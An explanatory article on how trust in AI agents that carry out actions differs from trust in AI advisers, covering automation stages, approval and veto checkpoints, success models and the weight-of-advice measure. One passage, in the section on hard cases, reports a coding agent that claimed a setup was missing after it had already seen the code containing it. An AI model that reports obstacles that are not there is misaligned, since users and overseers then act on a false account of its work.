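# How trust in AI agents that act differs from trust in AI systems that advise

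## Advice, action and trust: the terms and the question

Researchers who study trust in artificial intelligence (AI) ask when people depend on AI systems and whether those systems deserve trust. Most of this research concerns systems that advise a person, who then decides what to do. Agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also carry out tasks. They can book travel, pay online and send messages for their users.

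The same assistant can both advise and act. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had students use OpenClaw for both. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can browse the web, read and write files, execute commands and send messages. In one task, the student asks it to compare three internship offers by salary, commute, remote work and the projects on offer, and to recommend one. In the other, the student asks it to write to a professor for a clarification, drawing on meeting notes and project files, and to send the email. The student can ignore the recommendation and still has all three offers open, but nobody can recall the email once the professor has received it in the student's name.

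For the internship offers, the assistant is an *advisory system*, meaning that its output changes nothing until a person acts on it. For the email, it is an *acting agent*, which carries out actions on a person's behalf, so its output itself changes the world. The difference has little to do with how hard or important the task is, since choosing between three jobs matters more than writing a polite email.

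### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is a person's willingness to depend on a system whose behaviour they cannot fully check or control. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust between people similarly in 1995, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that much later work builds on, Lee and See call the 1995 definition the most widely used, but they define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. They consider willingness too close to behaviour, which also depends on workload and self-confidence.

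The student may think equally well of the assistant in both jobs and still be less willing to let it send the email, because there is more to lose if it gets the email wrong. A question about willingness should pick up that difference, which a question about attitude could miss.

*Reliance* is what the person does, such as following a recommendation, handing over a task, or leaving an agent unchecked. Trust and reliance often go together, but either can occur without the other. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) mention the opposite case, a person who has to rely on a system despite having little trust in it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what people will do.

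*Calibrated trust* rises and falls with how well a system performs. Trusting a system more than its performance warrants is likely to lead to *overreliance*, or depending on it where it is wrong, while trusting it too little tends to lead to *underreliance*, or failing to depend on it where it is right. Lee and See add that trust has poor resolution if it barely changes while the system's ability varies widely, and low functional specificity if people trust the system as a whole without distinguishing between its functions. A student's trust has low functional specificity if, after seeing several good comparisons of job offers, she concludes that the assistant must also be good at emailing professors. This mistake is probably more common with a general-purpose assistant than with an autopilot, because the assistant has many more functions.

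### Where advice stops

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the decision. Later writers usually call these functions stages.

| Stage | Three internship offers | Email to a professor |
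|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The assistant reads the offer letters | The assistant reads the notes and project files |
| Analysing it | The assistant compares pay, commute, remote work and projects | The assistant works out what needs clarifying |
| Selecting a decision | The assistant recommends one offer | The assistant settles the text of the message |
| Carrying it out | The student answers the employers | The assistant sends the email |

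In every row but the last, the assistant does much the same work in both columns. Advice, however sophisticated, stops at the third stage.

Within each stage, the model allows any level of automation from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can have different levels in different stages. At a low level of decision selection, an assistant might list the three offers and let the student rank them. At a higher level, it would pick the best one. When carrying out a decision, an agent might wait for permission before sending an email, or send it first and report afterwards. An agent can also act without deciding much. If the student dictates every word of the email, the assistant automates only the sending.

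An older approach ranks levels of automation on a single scale. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank published a list of ten levels, from human control to computer autonomy, that became a standard reference for designers. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He prefers to treat automation and human control as separate dimensions. An airbag and a surgical robot are both highly automated, but the airbag leaves no time for anyone to intervene, while the robot lets the surgeon cut more precisely than before. On the single scale, a person who moves from an AI adviser to an agent gives up control by definition, whereas on Shneiderman's two dimensions the amount they give up depends on the design. He also faults the four-stage model for treating full automation as the goal, but one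 can accept that criticism of what designers should aim for and still use the stages to locate the point where advice ends.

A single product can both advise and act. In an example from *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a user asks OpenClaw for a refrigerator that suits a small apartment and a given budget, and gets back a structured comparison of models. The same software can also operate the user's messaging channels. For programming tools, *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) distinguishes assistive trust, where the human remains the main decision-maker, from delegated trust, where the agent modifies code, runs tools or opens pull requests. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a shared body of code. Opening one is an action that colleagues can see, but it is also advice to the person who must decide whether to merge it. So "advisory"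 and "acting" describe the role a system plays towards a particular person at a particular moment, and the same software can change role halfway through a request.

### Two bodies of research

Most recent work on trust in AI advice consists of experiments on AI-assisted decisions. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of such experiments, sorts them by the decision task, the kind of AI and assistance, and the measures of success. Usually a participant faces a question with a known answer, sees an AI system's recommendation, and decides. Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and kept 22 studies that objectively measured whether people relied on advice when they should. Those studies had about 309 participants on average, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers. Seven simulated the AI instead of building one. The format gives researchers large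 samples and a clean record of each choice. It shows less about how people with a stake in the result behave, and Raees and Papangelis note that around half of the studies list this as a limitation of using lay participants.

Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, began with different concerns. Its subjects are pilots, ship's crews and plant operators who supervise automation while it runs. Lee and See open with an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash. They also describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. In paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. According to Shneiderman, critics in this field have long argued that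 people spend more effort monitoring an autonomous machine because they are unsure what it will do, and often perform worse as a result.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, call delegation to an agent "a different act from taking advice" and observe that most earlier research leaves the human as the decision-maker. They extend that description to the literature on trust in automation. This seems too sweeping, because that literature includes autopilots and ship navigation systems, which act rather than advise. In their theory, Lee and See define an agent as automation or a person that actively interacts with the environment on someone's behalf. Raees and Papangelis, writing about advice, define trust in terms very similar to Lee and See's. Human-factors researchers thus developed the concept of trust largely for machines that act, and it is now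 also used for machines that recommend. The question is whether findings about trust in advice also apply to agents that act.

Lee and See's theory is the obvious common ground, because it says what trust rests on in either role. They name three bases:

- Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past: how reliable and predictable it is, and how well it achieves the person's goals.
- Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
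- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it within that intent.

The scheme adapts Mayer and colleagues' account of trust between people, in which the counterparts of performance, process and purpose are ability, integrity and benevolence. For the email, performance would cover whether the assistant's past messages were accurate and well judged, process whether it consulted the right notes, and purpose whether its makers meant it to send mail for students.

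People also infer one basis of trust from another. They may see good results and infer a sound method, or know what a system is for and guess how it will behave. Lee and See argue that trust with several bases can be quite stable, while trust with only one can be volatile. A participant in an advice experiment who sees little besides a series of recommendations must judge the system mainly by its performance, and infer its method and purpose.

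### What advice research takes for granted

Results about trust in advice depend on features that advice nearly always has, so researchers seldom need to mention them. Five of these features matter when the system acts.

1. The person sees the output before it takes effect. There is a *decision checkpoint*, a moment at which a person can see what the system proposes and refuse it. Raees and Papangelis found three competing views of appropriate reliance in the literature, and all three assume that the human receives advice, keeps control and makes the final decision without handing execution to the system.

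2. Researchers can measure reliance against the person's own judgement. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could revise. The first answer separates influence from coincidence. Someone who starts out wrong, receives correct advice and switches has relied on the AI correctly. Someone who held the same answer all along may not have relied on it at all, although the final answers are identical. The weight of advice, meaning the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that their final estimate covers, needs that first answer too.

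3. Feedback concerns single recommendations. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an advice experiment with school science questions and diagnosis problems, the set-up assumes that the user can see the correct answer after each problem. The user can then learn, one recommendation at a time, when the system deserves trust. Even a study that withholds the answers from participants can score each recommendation separately.

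4. An error does harm only if someone accepts it. Overreliance in this literature means accepting incorrect advice, so a wrong recommendation that the participant rejects counts in the participant's favour. If the assistant misreads a salary in one of the offer letters and the student notices, the mistake has cost a few minutes.

5. The person who decides answers for the result. This condition is the most tacit of the five. Raees and Papangelis describe the human as responsible for making the final decision, which is a statement about who chooses, and the step from there to who bears the blame usually goes unargued. With advice the step looks safe enough. A student who takes the wrong internship on the assistant's recommendation still took it.

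The conditions depend on one another. An error can be harmless until someone accepts it, and the person can claim to have decided, only because there is a moment for accepting or refusing. Comparison with the person's own judgement depends less on the other conditions. A researcher could ask for the student's own draft of the email before the agent sends its version, even if the student never gets to choose between them.

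To apply a finding about advice to agents, one has to show that each condition still holds or that something else serves the same purpose. Wheeler and colleagues cite a finding that explanations can make people follow AI recommendations more often without making the joint decisions more accurate. Applying this to the email assumes that the student reads the explanation while the message can still be stopped, and that someone can establish what the student would otherwise have written and whether this particular message was a mistake. An *approval prompt*, in which the agent asks permission before a particular action, might give the student a chance to stop the message. An *action trace*, the record of the steps an agent took to reach its result, might help with judging the work. If a condition fails and nothing replaces it, the finding may still be true of agents, but the advice experiment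 is no longer evidence for that.

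## Losing the chance to decide before the AI's output takes effect

A decision checkpoint requires that the person can see what the system proposes, that the proposal has not yet taken effect, and that the person has enough time and knowledge to refuse it. The internship recommendation meets all three conditions almost by default, since the offers stay open while the student reads. An email that the assistant writes and sends in one step meets none of them.

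A pop-up window is enough to satisfy the first two requirements, so most disputes will be about the third. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) make a similar point about human oversight in general. Someone who formally has the last word may just rubber-stamp the machine's proposals unless they have the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest them. The definition leaves out incentives and engagement because they affect whether a person uses a checkpoint, not whether one exists.

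### Four hard cases

Suppose the assistant shows the student the email for five seconds and then sends it unless she clicks "stop". In that time she can read perhaps twenty words, and she cannot compare any of them with her notes. She might catch a wrong recipient, but she can't check the content before the email goes out. A longer email would need a longer window, but some decisions need very little time. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), a handbook chapter on how people and computers share control, describes the collision avoidance system in airliners, which gives pilots instructions such as "climb". Pilots are supposed to start the manoeuvre within five seconds, though they may disregard the instruction if they are sure it is wrong. Five seconds may be enough for a trained pilot to judge a one-word instruction.

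In another case, the student approves a plan to read the notes, find the open question, and ask the professor about it. While reading, the assistant discovers that the notes and the project files give different deadlines. It picks one and writes the email accordingly. The student had no chance to review that choice because it came up only after she had approved the plan. Similar things happen with coding agents. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) examines a recorded session in which an agent reported that the setup for npm, a tool for installing JavaScript packages, was missing, although it had already inspected source code that contained the setup. A user who had only approved the plan in advance would have had no say in how the agent dealt with this imaginary problem.

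An assistant might also hold a finished draft for an hour and send it unless the user cancels. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), discussing systems that identify and engage targets, describes a human as *in the loop* if the action needs their authorisation and *on the loop* if it goes ahead unless they abort it. The model treats the two as equivalent except that one lets the person stay passive. Treating them as equivalent is reasonable for a student who has read the draft and made up her mind. If she is asleep, however, an assistant that waits for approval leaves the email unsent, while one that waits for an objection sends it. The hour gives her a chance to decide only if she knows about the draft and could look at it in that time.

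Finally, the student may accept the recommended internship without reading the comparison. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno call this delegation, their term for adopting an AI recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking. They concede that nobody yet knows how common it is. On the three requirements above, the student had a checkpoint and did not use it. She can start reading the comparisons tomorrow without any change to the software, but no amount of care helps her once the assistant has sent the email. This difference shrinks if recommendations arrive faster than anyone can read them, because the person then has no time to refuse.

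### Approval, veto, interruption and undoing

A person can stop or reverse an agent's action in four ways, which differ in what happens if the person does nothing.

| Form of control | If the person does nothing | What stepping in achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The action does not happen | Prevents the action |
| Veto within a time limit | The action happens when the time is up | Prevents the action |
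| Interruption during the work | The work continues | Prevents the remaining steps |
| Undoing afterwards | The effects remain | Reverses whatever is reversible |

Approval and veto can let a person check the whole action before it takes effect. Interruption can do this only for the remaining steps. Undoing an action is not a checkpoint, because the action has already taken effect.

An agent that carries out actions can still let a person decide first. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) models a robot and a human operator, and separates proposing an action, evaluating it and executing it. When the robot advises, the operator evaluates the proposal and carries it out. When the robot requests authorisation, the operator evaluates the proposal in the same way, but the robot carries it out. In principle, then, an agent that asks before every action leaves the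 person in much the same position as an adviser does, although people may respond to such requests differently. The person loses the chance to decide when the agent goes straight from proposal to execution.

In Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level list, the system needs the person's approval to act at level 5, gives them a limited time to veto the action at level 6, and acts first and informs them afterwards at level 7. Inagaki notes that the human keeps final authority only up to level 5. The list doesn't account for whether an action can be undone. An agent that edits a document and lets the user restore the old version with one click sits at level 7, yet it leaves the user more control than a level 6 agent that gives them five seconds to stop an email. This is a good reason to follow Shneiderman in rating automation and human control separately.

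People may also want different forms of control for different reasons. Inagaki reports a simulation of a nuclear plant emergency that required shutting off the coolant flow in a pipe. A veto gave the shortest expected completion time, while having the system act first and inform the operator afterwards was best for mental workload. Neither result shows which arrangement best stops wrong actions.

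People can interrupt an automated system only if they know that something needs interrupting. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) collects 37 accidents, including one on a 1994 flight near Chicago. Ice had built up on the wings, and the crew did not know that the autopilot was countering a tendency to turn right. When the autopilot reached the limit of what it could correct, it disengaged, the aircraft rolled sharply, and the crew could not recover. The attempt to interrupt also has to work. In a crash at Nagoya the same year, which Inagaki describes, a pilot accidentally set the autopilot to abort the landing, then tried to land anyway by pushing against the controls. He did not follow the procedure for cancelling the command, so the autopilot corrected for his inputs as if they were a disturbance.

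### When a checkpoint helps and when it hurts

A checkpoint lets people stop bad proposals, but it also lets them stop good ones. A simple model shows how the two effects compare.

Let *p* be the chance that the system's proposal is right. A person who receives the proposal as advice follows it with probability *a* if it is right and *b* if it is wrong. If they reject it, they do the task themselves, and succeed with probability *q*₁ where the advice was right and *q*₂ where it was wrong. This gives:

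Success with advice = *p*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*q*₁] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*q*₂

An agent that acts without asking succeeds whenever it is right. When it is wrong, someone may still catch and repair the error in time, which happens with probability *c*:

Success with an acting agent = *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*

In this example, *a* = 0.85, *q*₁ = 0.7, *b* = 0.5 and *q*₂ = 0.6. These values are illustrative, not measured. Setting *q*₂ below *q*₁ reflects the guess that tasks the system gets wrong tend to be harder for people too.

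| Chance that the system is right | Successes per 1,000 tasks with advice | With an agent, no errors repaired | With an agent, 15% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 759 | 700 | 745 |
| 0.8 | 824 | 800 | 830 |
| 0.9 | 890 | 900 | 915 |

If nobody repairs the agent's errors, advice is clearly better at *p* = 0.7 (0.76 against 0.70 for the agent) and slightly worse at *p* = 0.9 (0.89 against 0.90). In a thousand tasks at *p* = 0.9, the system gets 900 right. The person rejects 135 of these correct proposals and then fails at about 40 of those tasks. They also reject 50 of the 100 wrong proposals and get 30 of those tasks right. Overall, the person's review reduces the number of successful tasks by about 10.

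In general, the checkpoint lowers the success rate by *p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *q*₁), which is 0.045*p* with these values. It raises the rate by (1 − *p*)[(1 − *b*)*q*₂ − *c*], or (1 − *p*)(0.30 − *c*), where *c* is subtracted because someone would have repaired those errors anyway. The loss and gain are equal near *p* = 0.87 with *c* = 0, and near *p* = 0.77 with *c* = 0.15. If people can repair 30% of errors after the fact, the checkpoint does not raise the success rate at any level of accuracy. If the person followed only 30% of wrong advice instead of 50%, the crossing point with *c* = 0 would rise slightly, from 0.87 to 0.90. A person who never rejected a good proposal would never do worse with a checkpoint than with an agent whose errors nobody repairs, but people do reject good proposals.

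So far every error has counted the same. If an error by action instead does three times as much harm as an error by the person's own decision, the ranking at *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 0 reverses. Advice leads to about 110 errors per thousand tasks, or 110 units of harm, while the agent's 100 errors do 300 units. The ranking would reverse even if the agent's errors did only about 11% more harm. When they do three times as much, the agent has to be right about 98% of the time to be the better choice, and repairing 15% of its errors hardly lowers that figure.

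Whether a threefold cost is realistic depends on the task. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) argues that the benefits of automation build up gradually over many successes, while failures such as a deleted production database are abrupt, hard to reverse, and can spread before anyone detects them. This argument is strong when an agent works through long chains of steps on important records. It is weaker for a single email, because a tactless message to a professor does about as much damage whether or not the student approved it first.

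The model's probabilities are also fixed, although Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it. In particular, *c* may fall as *p* rises. According to Tan and colleagues, earlier research suggests that passive monitoring makes it harder to take over in time, and that high reliability in the past may make people complacent. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time and its user repairs 30% of the errors, for a success rate of 86%. If the developer raises the agent's accuracy to 85% and the user stops checking, the success rate falls to 85%. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, similarly warned that industrial automation can expand the human operator's problems instead of removing them.

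### Other analyses of who should act

Human-factors researchers have long made calculations of this kind. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the harm from wrong decisions and the benefit from right ones, and the prior probability of a failure. Suppose one case in a hundred is a failure. The machine misses 2% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of normal cases, while the person misses 20% and raises a false alarm in 1%. If a miss does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, the machine's expected harm is only a third of the person's. If a miss does ten times as much harm, the person is the better choice, so error rates alone are not enough to decide who should act, as with the threefold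 cost above.

Their criterion picks either the person or the machine, but a person with an adviser decides jointly with it. *Systems with Human Monitors* analyses the joint case, treating the human and the automated monitor as noisy channels with partly correlated errors. Designers usually set the alarm threshold that gives the best balance of detections and false alarms for the machine alone, and the analysis shows that this does not give the best joint performance. By the same reasoning, the settings that make a system a good agent may not make it the best adviser.

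Whether the human or the computer should have authority can depend on the time available, even within a single task. Inagaki analysed who should decide when an engine fails during take-off. The crew has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, understand the situation, decide, and begin to brake. His model allows for false alerts, for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, and for consequences of wrong or late decisions that vary with circumstances. He concludes that the pilot should have authority while the aircraft is far below the speed at which it has to continue the take-off. Close to that speed, the computer should have authority if the pilot may hesitate, and in between it depends on the situation. A display that shows "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure" would make the pilot's job easier, but in experiments a better display alone was less accurate than shifting authority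 between pilot and computer.

Shekhar and colleagues compare advice with full autonomy in a worked example about three bridges. The operator, who does not look far ahead, would take a safe bridge worth 16.6 points. The robot on its own would take one worth about 120. It can also advise the operator to take the third bridge, which is worth about 132 if the operator crosses it. Advice then beats full autonomy only if the operator accepts it with a probability of about 0.90 or more, so the 0.85 assumed for *a* above would not be enough. But the checkpoint has no errors to catch in this example, because the robot always proposes the best option. Refusing the proposal can only do harm, and advice has an advantage only because the operator would lose fewer points than the robot by crossing the third bridge.

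They also illustrate low attention with an operator who accepts only 20% of the advice, which lowers its value to about 40. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno worry about the opposite case, in which a hurried person approves everything. In the success model that means *a* = *b* = 1, so advice succeeds with probability *p*, the same as an agent whose errors nobody repairs. It is hard to say in general which kind of inattention is more common, but the two need different remedies.

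Checking also takes time, which the success model leaves out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets the cost of reviewing an action against the expected harm from an unreviewed one. If *s* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *r* the cost of a review, *h* the harm, and *β* the extent to which errors spread through other unreviewed actions, the expected cost per action is:

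*r*(1 − *s*) + *hs*(1 + *βs*)

If errors do not spread, reviewing everything is best when the harm, *h*, is greater than the burden of a review, *r*, and reviewing nothing is best otherwise. If errors spread, reviewing only some actions can be best. In one worked case, the best policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed when *h* is about a third of *r*, 8% when *h* is 80% of *r*, and none when *h* exceeds *r*. The formula assumes that a review removes the harm entirely, but the person in the success model turns only 30% of wrong proposals into successes. For such a reviewer, even if errors do not spread, *h* would have to be more than three times *r* before checking was worthwhile, and this calculation ignores the good proposals the reviewer spoils.

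*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) looks at the same trade-off from the agent's side. An agent should seek support when this would improve its output enough to justify the burden of asking, not whenever it is unsure. For example, an assistant that can't tell which of two deadlines is right gains nothing by asking a student who also doesn't know.

In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, Dixon (2026) treats an AI's authority as a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. In his model, an organisation acts on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from an independently validated process, and it adjusts the weight as it gathers evidence about the AI. An investment fund can do this by giving an AI's proposed portfolio a weight of 60%, but the method doesn't work for the student's email, which is either sent or not. For actions like hers, the AI's authority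 can still vary by type of message, with routine ones sent directly and unusual ones held for approval.

Success rates and costs also leave out what people want to do themselves. Goodrich and Boer argue in *Designing Human-Centered Automation* (2000) that the choice between assisting and replacing an operator must consider the operator's autonomy and preferences as well as the technology. The student may want to write to her professor herself even if the assistant would do it slightly better.

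### What trust has to cover

A student can examine a recommendation, so she needs to trust only the parts she cannot check. When she hands over a task, she has no output to examine yet. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) links this difference to the stage of automation. A person complies or does not comply with a decision the machine proposes, but relies or does not rely on actions it carries out. Trust in an agent therefore has to cover outputs the person has not seen, including its responses to situations nobody anticipated. A good record is evidence about these outputs only if future tasks resemble past ones. How the system works and what its designers built it for, which Lee and See call process and purpose, probably matter more when the student delegates a task than when she can read a recommendation.

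The person also has to trust their own ability to catch errors. With advice, self-confidence is mostly about whether they could do the task without help, such as choosing the internship or writing the email. With an agent, it is about *c*, the chance that they notice an error and repair it in time. That takes a different skill, and someone who writes excellent emails may never check the "sent" folder.

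Someone who misjudges *c* can choose badly even when their trust in the agent is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time and the student knows this. She believes she would catch and repair half of its errors, so she expects a success rate of 0.90 if it acts for her and 0.82 if it only advises. If she in fact repairs none, the success rate when it acts is 0.80, and she would have done better with advice. A study that compared her trust only with the assistant's accuracy would miss her mistake about *c*.

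## Weight of advice, and whether an acting agent has an equivalent

Researchers must measure how much a person relies on an assistant before they can compare that reliance with the assistant's accuracy. The standard measure in advice research is the weight of advice, which comes from a simple experiment.

### The judge-advisor experiment

The participant in a judge-advisor experiment is the judge, and the adviser is another person or an algorithm. The judge first estimates a quantity alone, such as the distance between two cities. Then the judge sees the adviser's estimate and gives a final one, which may be the same as the first. As a formula, the weight of advice is:

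Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the judge first estimates 200, the adviser says 300 and the judge settles on 240, the judge has moved 40 of the 100 units towards the advice, so the weight is 0.4. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it completely. According to *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, researchers favour numerical tasks because these allow a continuous measure.

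Weight of advice can also be compared with the weight that would make the judge most accurate on average. If judge and adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent, that weight is 0.5, which means averaging the two estimates. If their accuracy differs but their errors are still independent, and neither tends to err in one direction, the best weight is σ_J² / (σ_J² + σ_A²), where σ_J² and σ_A² are the variances of the judge's and the adviser's errors. It is 0.75 when the judge's error variance is three times the adviser's.

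Weight of advice misses some effects. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* distinguishes between revising a best guess and revising the probabilities of all possible answers. A judge who says 200, hears 205 and stays at 200 has a weight of 0, even if the advice has made her much more confident.

### How much weight people give to advice

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 effect sizes from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight of advice was 0.39, so people typically moved less than halfway towards the advice, which researchers call egocentric discounting. The true average may be lower, because the data showed signs of publication bias and researchers usually record people who move away from the advice as 0 rather than as a negative number.

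People moved 32% of the way towards advice from advisers described as low in quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it was high in quality. They barely distinguished a poor adviser from one they knew nothing about. With neutral advisers, they moved 35% of the way on questions with an objective answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. Age, gender and the individualism of the participants' culture did not predict how far people moved.

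Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used the measure in most of their six experiments. In three of them, all participants received the same numerical advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants gave more weight to advice said to come from an algorithm when they guessed a person's weight from a photograph (0.45 against 0.30), forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and predicted how attractive someone would find a potential date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, and on average they expected the opposite. In another experiment, 75% of the participants who could choose their adviser preferred the algorithm to another participant.

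This preference weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Participants estimated how a US state ranked by number of departing air passengers, and were paid for accuracy. Before making an estimate or seeing any information about the state, they chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. 88% chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Logg and colleagues had to drop weight of advice as a measure in this experiment because it cannot represent advice from oneself.

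The weight people gave to advice also varied with expertise. Seventy US national security professionals and 301 members of the public made forecasts about business and world politics. The public gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice, while the professionals heavily discounted both. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

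People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight. In a follow-up, one group received an estimate from a single person and gave it a weight of 0.24. Another group received an estimate that an algorithm had computed from the estimates of 314 people and gave it a weight of 0.34. Logg and colleagues argue that the second group should have adopted the algorithm's estimate outright, so it fell further short of its ideal weight than the first group did.

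### What an average weight can hide

An average weight of 0.4 need not mean that anyone moved 40% of the way. Each of these invented groups of 100 judges has that average:

| Group | Ignore the advice | Move part of the way | Adopt the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100, each with a weight of 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| C | 30 | 60, each with a weight of 0.5 | 10 |

Suppose these judges had to choose either their own answer or the adviser's. If each chose the answer they had given more weight, nobody in group A would choose the adviser's, and 40 people in group B would. In group C, between 10 and 70 would, depending on what the people who had weighted both answers equally chose. The average weight therefore can't be used to predict how many people would hand over a decision.

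Real data look more like group C. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) shows that the weights in several studies have peaks at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. It uses a hurdle model, which splits advice-taking into two stages. The judge first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. A judge who compromises then decides how far to move. The model estimates separately how a feature of the advice, such as its source, affects each stage.

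In a reanalysis of Logg and colleagues' data, the preference for algorithms came from the first stage. Calling the adviser an algorithm made people more likely to adopt its estimate outright, but did not explain how far people moved when they compromised. This was true of both lay people and experts, so the experts' low average weight of advice may have hidden some preference for algorithms.

*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, applied a model of this kind to over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was relatively rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. The model's first stage is probably more useful for predicting what people will do with an agent, since deciding whether to hand over a task is also a choice between whole options.

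### Applying the measure to a flight booking

Suppose a student asks an agent to book her a flight home for less than €350, and the agent buys a ticket without checking with her.

| What the measure needs | Advice on a distance | An agent books a flight |
|---|---|---|
| A first judgement | The judge's own estimate | Usually none, since the student has not looked at flights |
| A visible recommendation | The adviser's estimate | None before the purchase |
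| A scale on which to move part of the way | Any number between the two estimates | None, since she cannot take 40% of one flight and 60% of another |
| The last word | The judge's final estimate | The agent's purchase, even if she can cancel it later |

All four are missing, but only two are missing because the agent acts. A researcher could restore the first judgement by having the student pick a flight before the agent starts, though this would remove much of the reason for using an agent and might make her more attached to her own choice.

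The scale is missing because of the task, since a student choosing between three internship offers cannot move part of the way towards a recommendation either. For choices like these, researchers often use the switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their first answer to adopt the AI's advice. This measure needs no scale, but people still have to see the advice and be able to change their answer.

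When an agent acts, the student no longer sees a recommendation or makes the final decision. A weight computed from the price would only show who delegated, which the researcher already knows. Suppose the student would have chosen a €200 flight and the agent buys one for €300. The agent's choice is both the advice and the final decision, so the weight is (300 − 200)/(300 − 200) = 1. It would also be 1 for any other price, whether the student was nervous or confident. A student who books her own flight never sees a recommendation, so she has no weight.

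If the agent instead shows her the flight and waits for approval, she again receives a recommendation and makes the final decision. A researcher who had recorded her first choice could then compute a switch fraction for the agent's proposals. That would measure how she responds to proposals, but not how far she would trust the agent to buy without asking.

### Possible substitutes

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) points to evidence that reported trust and actual reliance can diverge, so asking people how much they trust an agent may not show how much they rely on it. Four kinds of behaviour could serve as measures instead, though each also depends on things other than trust.

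The most obvious equivalent of weight of advice for an acting agent is the share of tasks a person hands over to it. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, recorded how 73 students carried out 16 tasks in a web application, such as creating a post or deleting a user. One group had only the ordinary forms and buttons, a second could also ask an AI agent to do the task, and a third was told to use the agent as much as possible. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in use of the agent. Whether a task involved reading, creating, changing or deleting data had no significant relationship with delegation. But the application was built for the experiment, and a wrong deletion probably had little consequence for the students, so this result is weak evidence that they trusted the agent equally with all four kinds of task.

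Dizon and colleagues measured reliance by counting chat exchanges with the agent, which they call a proxy for reliance and not a direct measure of trust. A student whose request fails twice will send more messages than one whose request works immediately, and so will seem more reliant. Using the agent also saved clicks and scrolling, though not time, and people may delegate to save effort. They may also keep a task because they enjoy it. The survey by Wheeler and colleagues covers the related concern that automation may make an activity less valuable or fulfilling.

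The share of tasks people hand over also depends on their self-confidence. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a classic view that people compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves. The bonus experiment by Logg and colleagues shows how much the alternative to the algorithm can matter. The two groups had almost the same confidence in the algorithm, with average ratings of 3.80 and 3.72, but 88% of one group chose it, compared with 66% of the other. Treating these shares as measures of trust in the algorithm would greatly overstate how much the groups' trust differed.

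The extent of edits is closer to the weight of advice, since a person can change a little or a lot of an agent's draft. But the amount of text changed is a poor measure of how serious the problem was. If an agent drafts a student's email to a professor, correcting one wrong date may matter more than rewriting two paragraphs in a friendlier tone. No edits might mean that she approved of every word or that she never read it. Unless she wrote her own draft first, researchers also cannot tell whether the agent influenced her or she would have written much the same thing anyway. And they can use this measure only if she has a chance to edit the email before the agent sends it.

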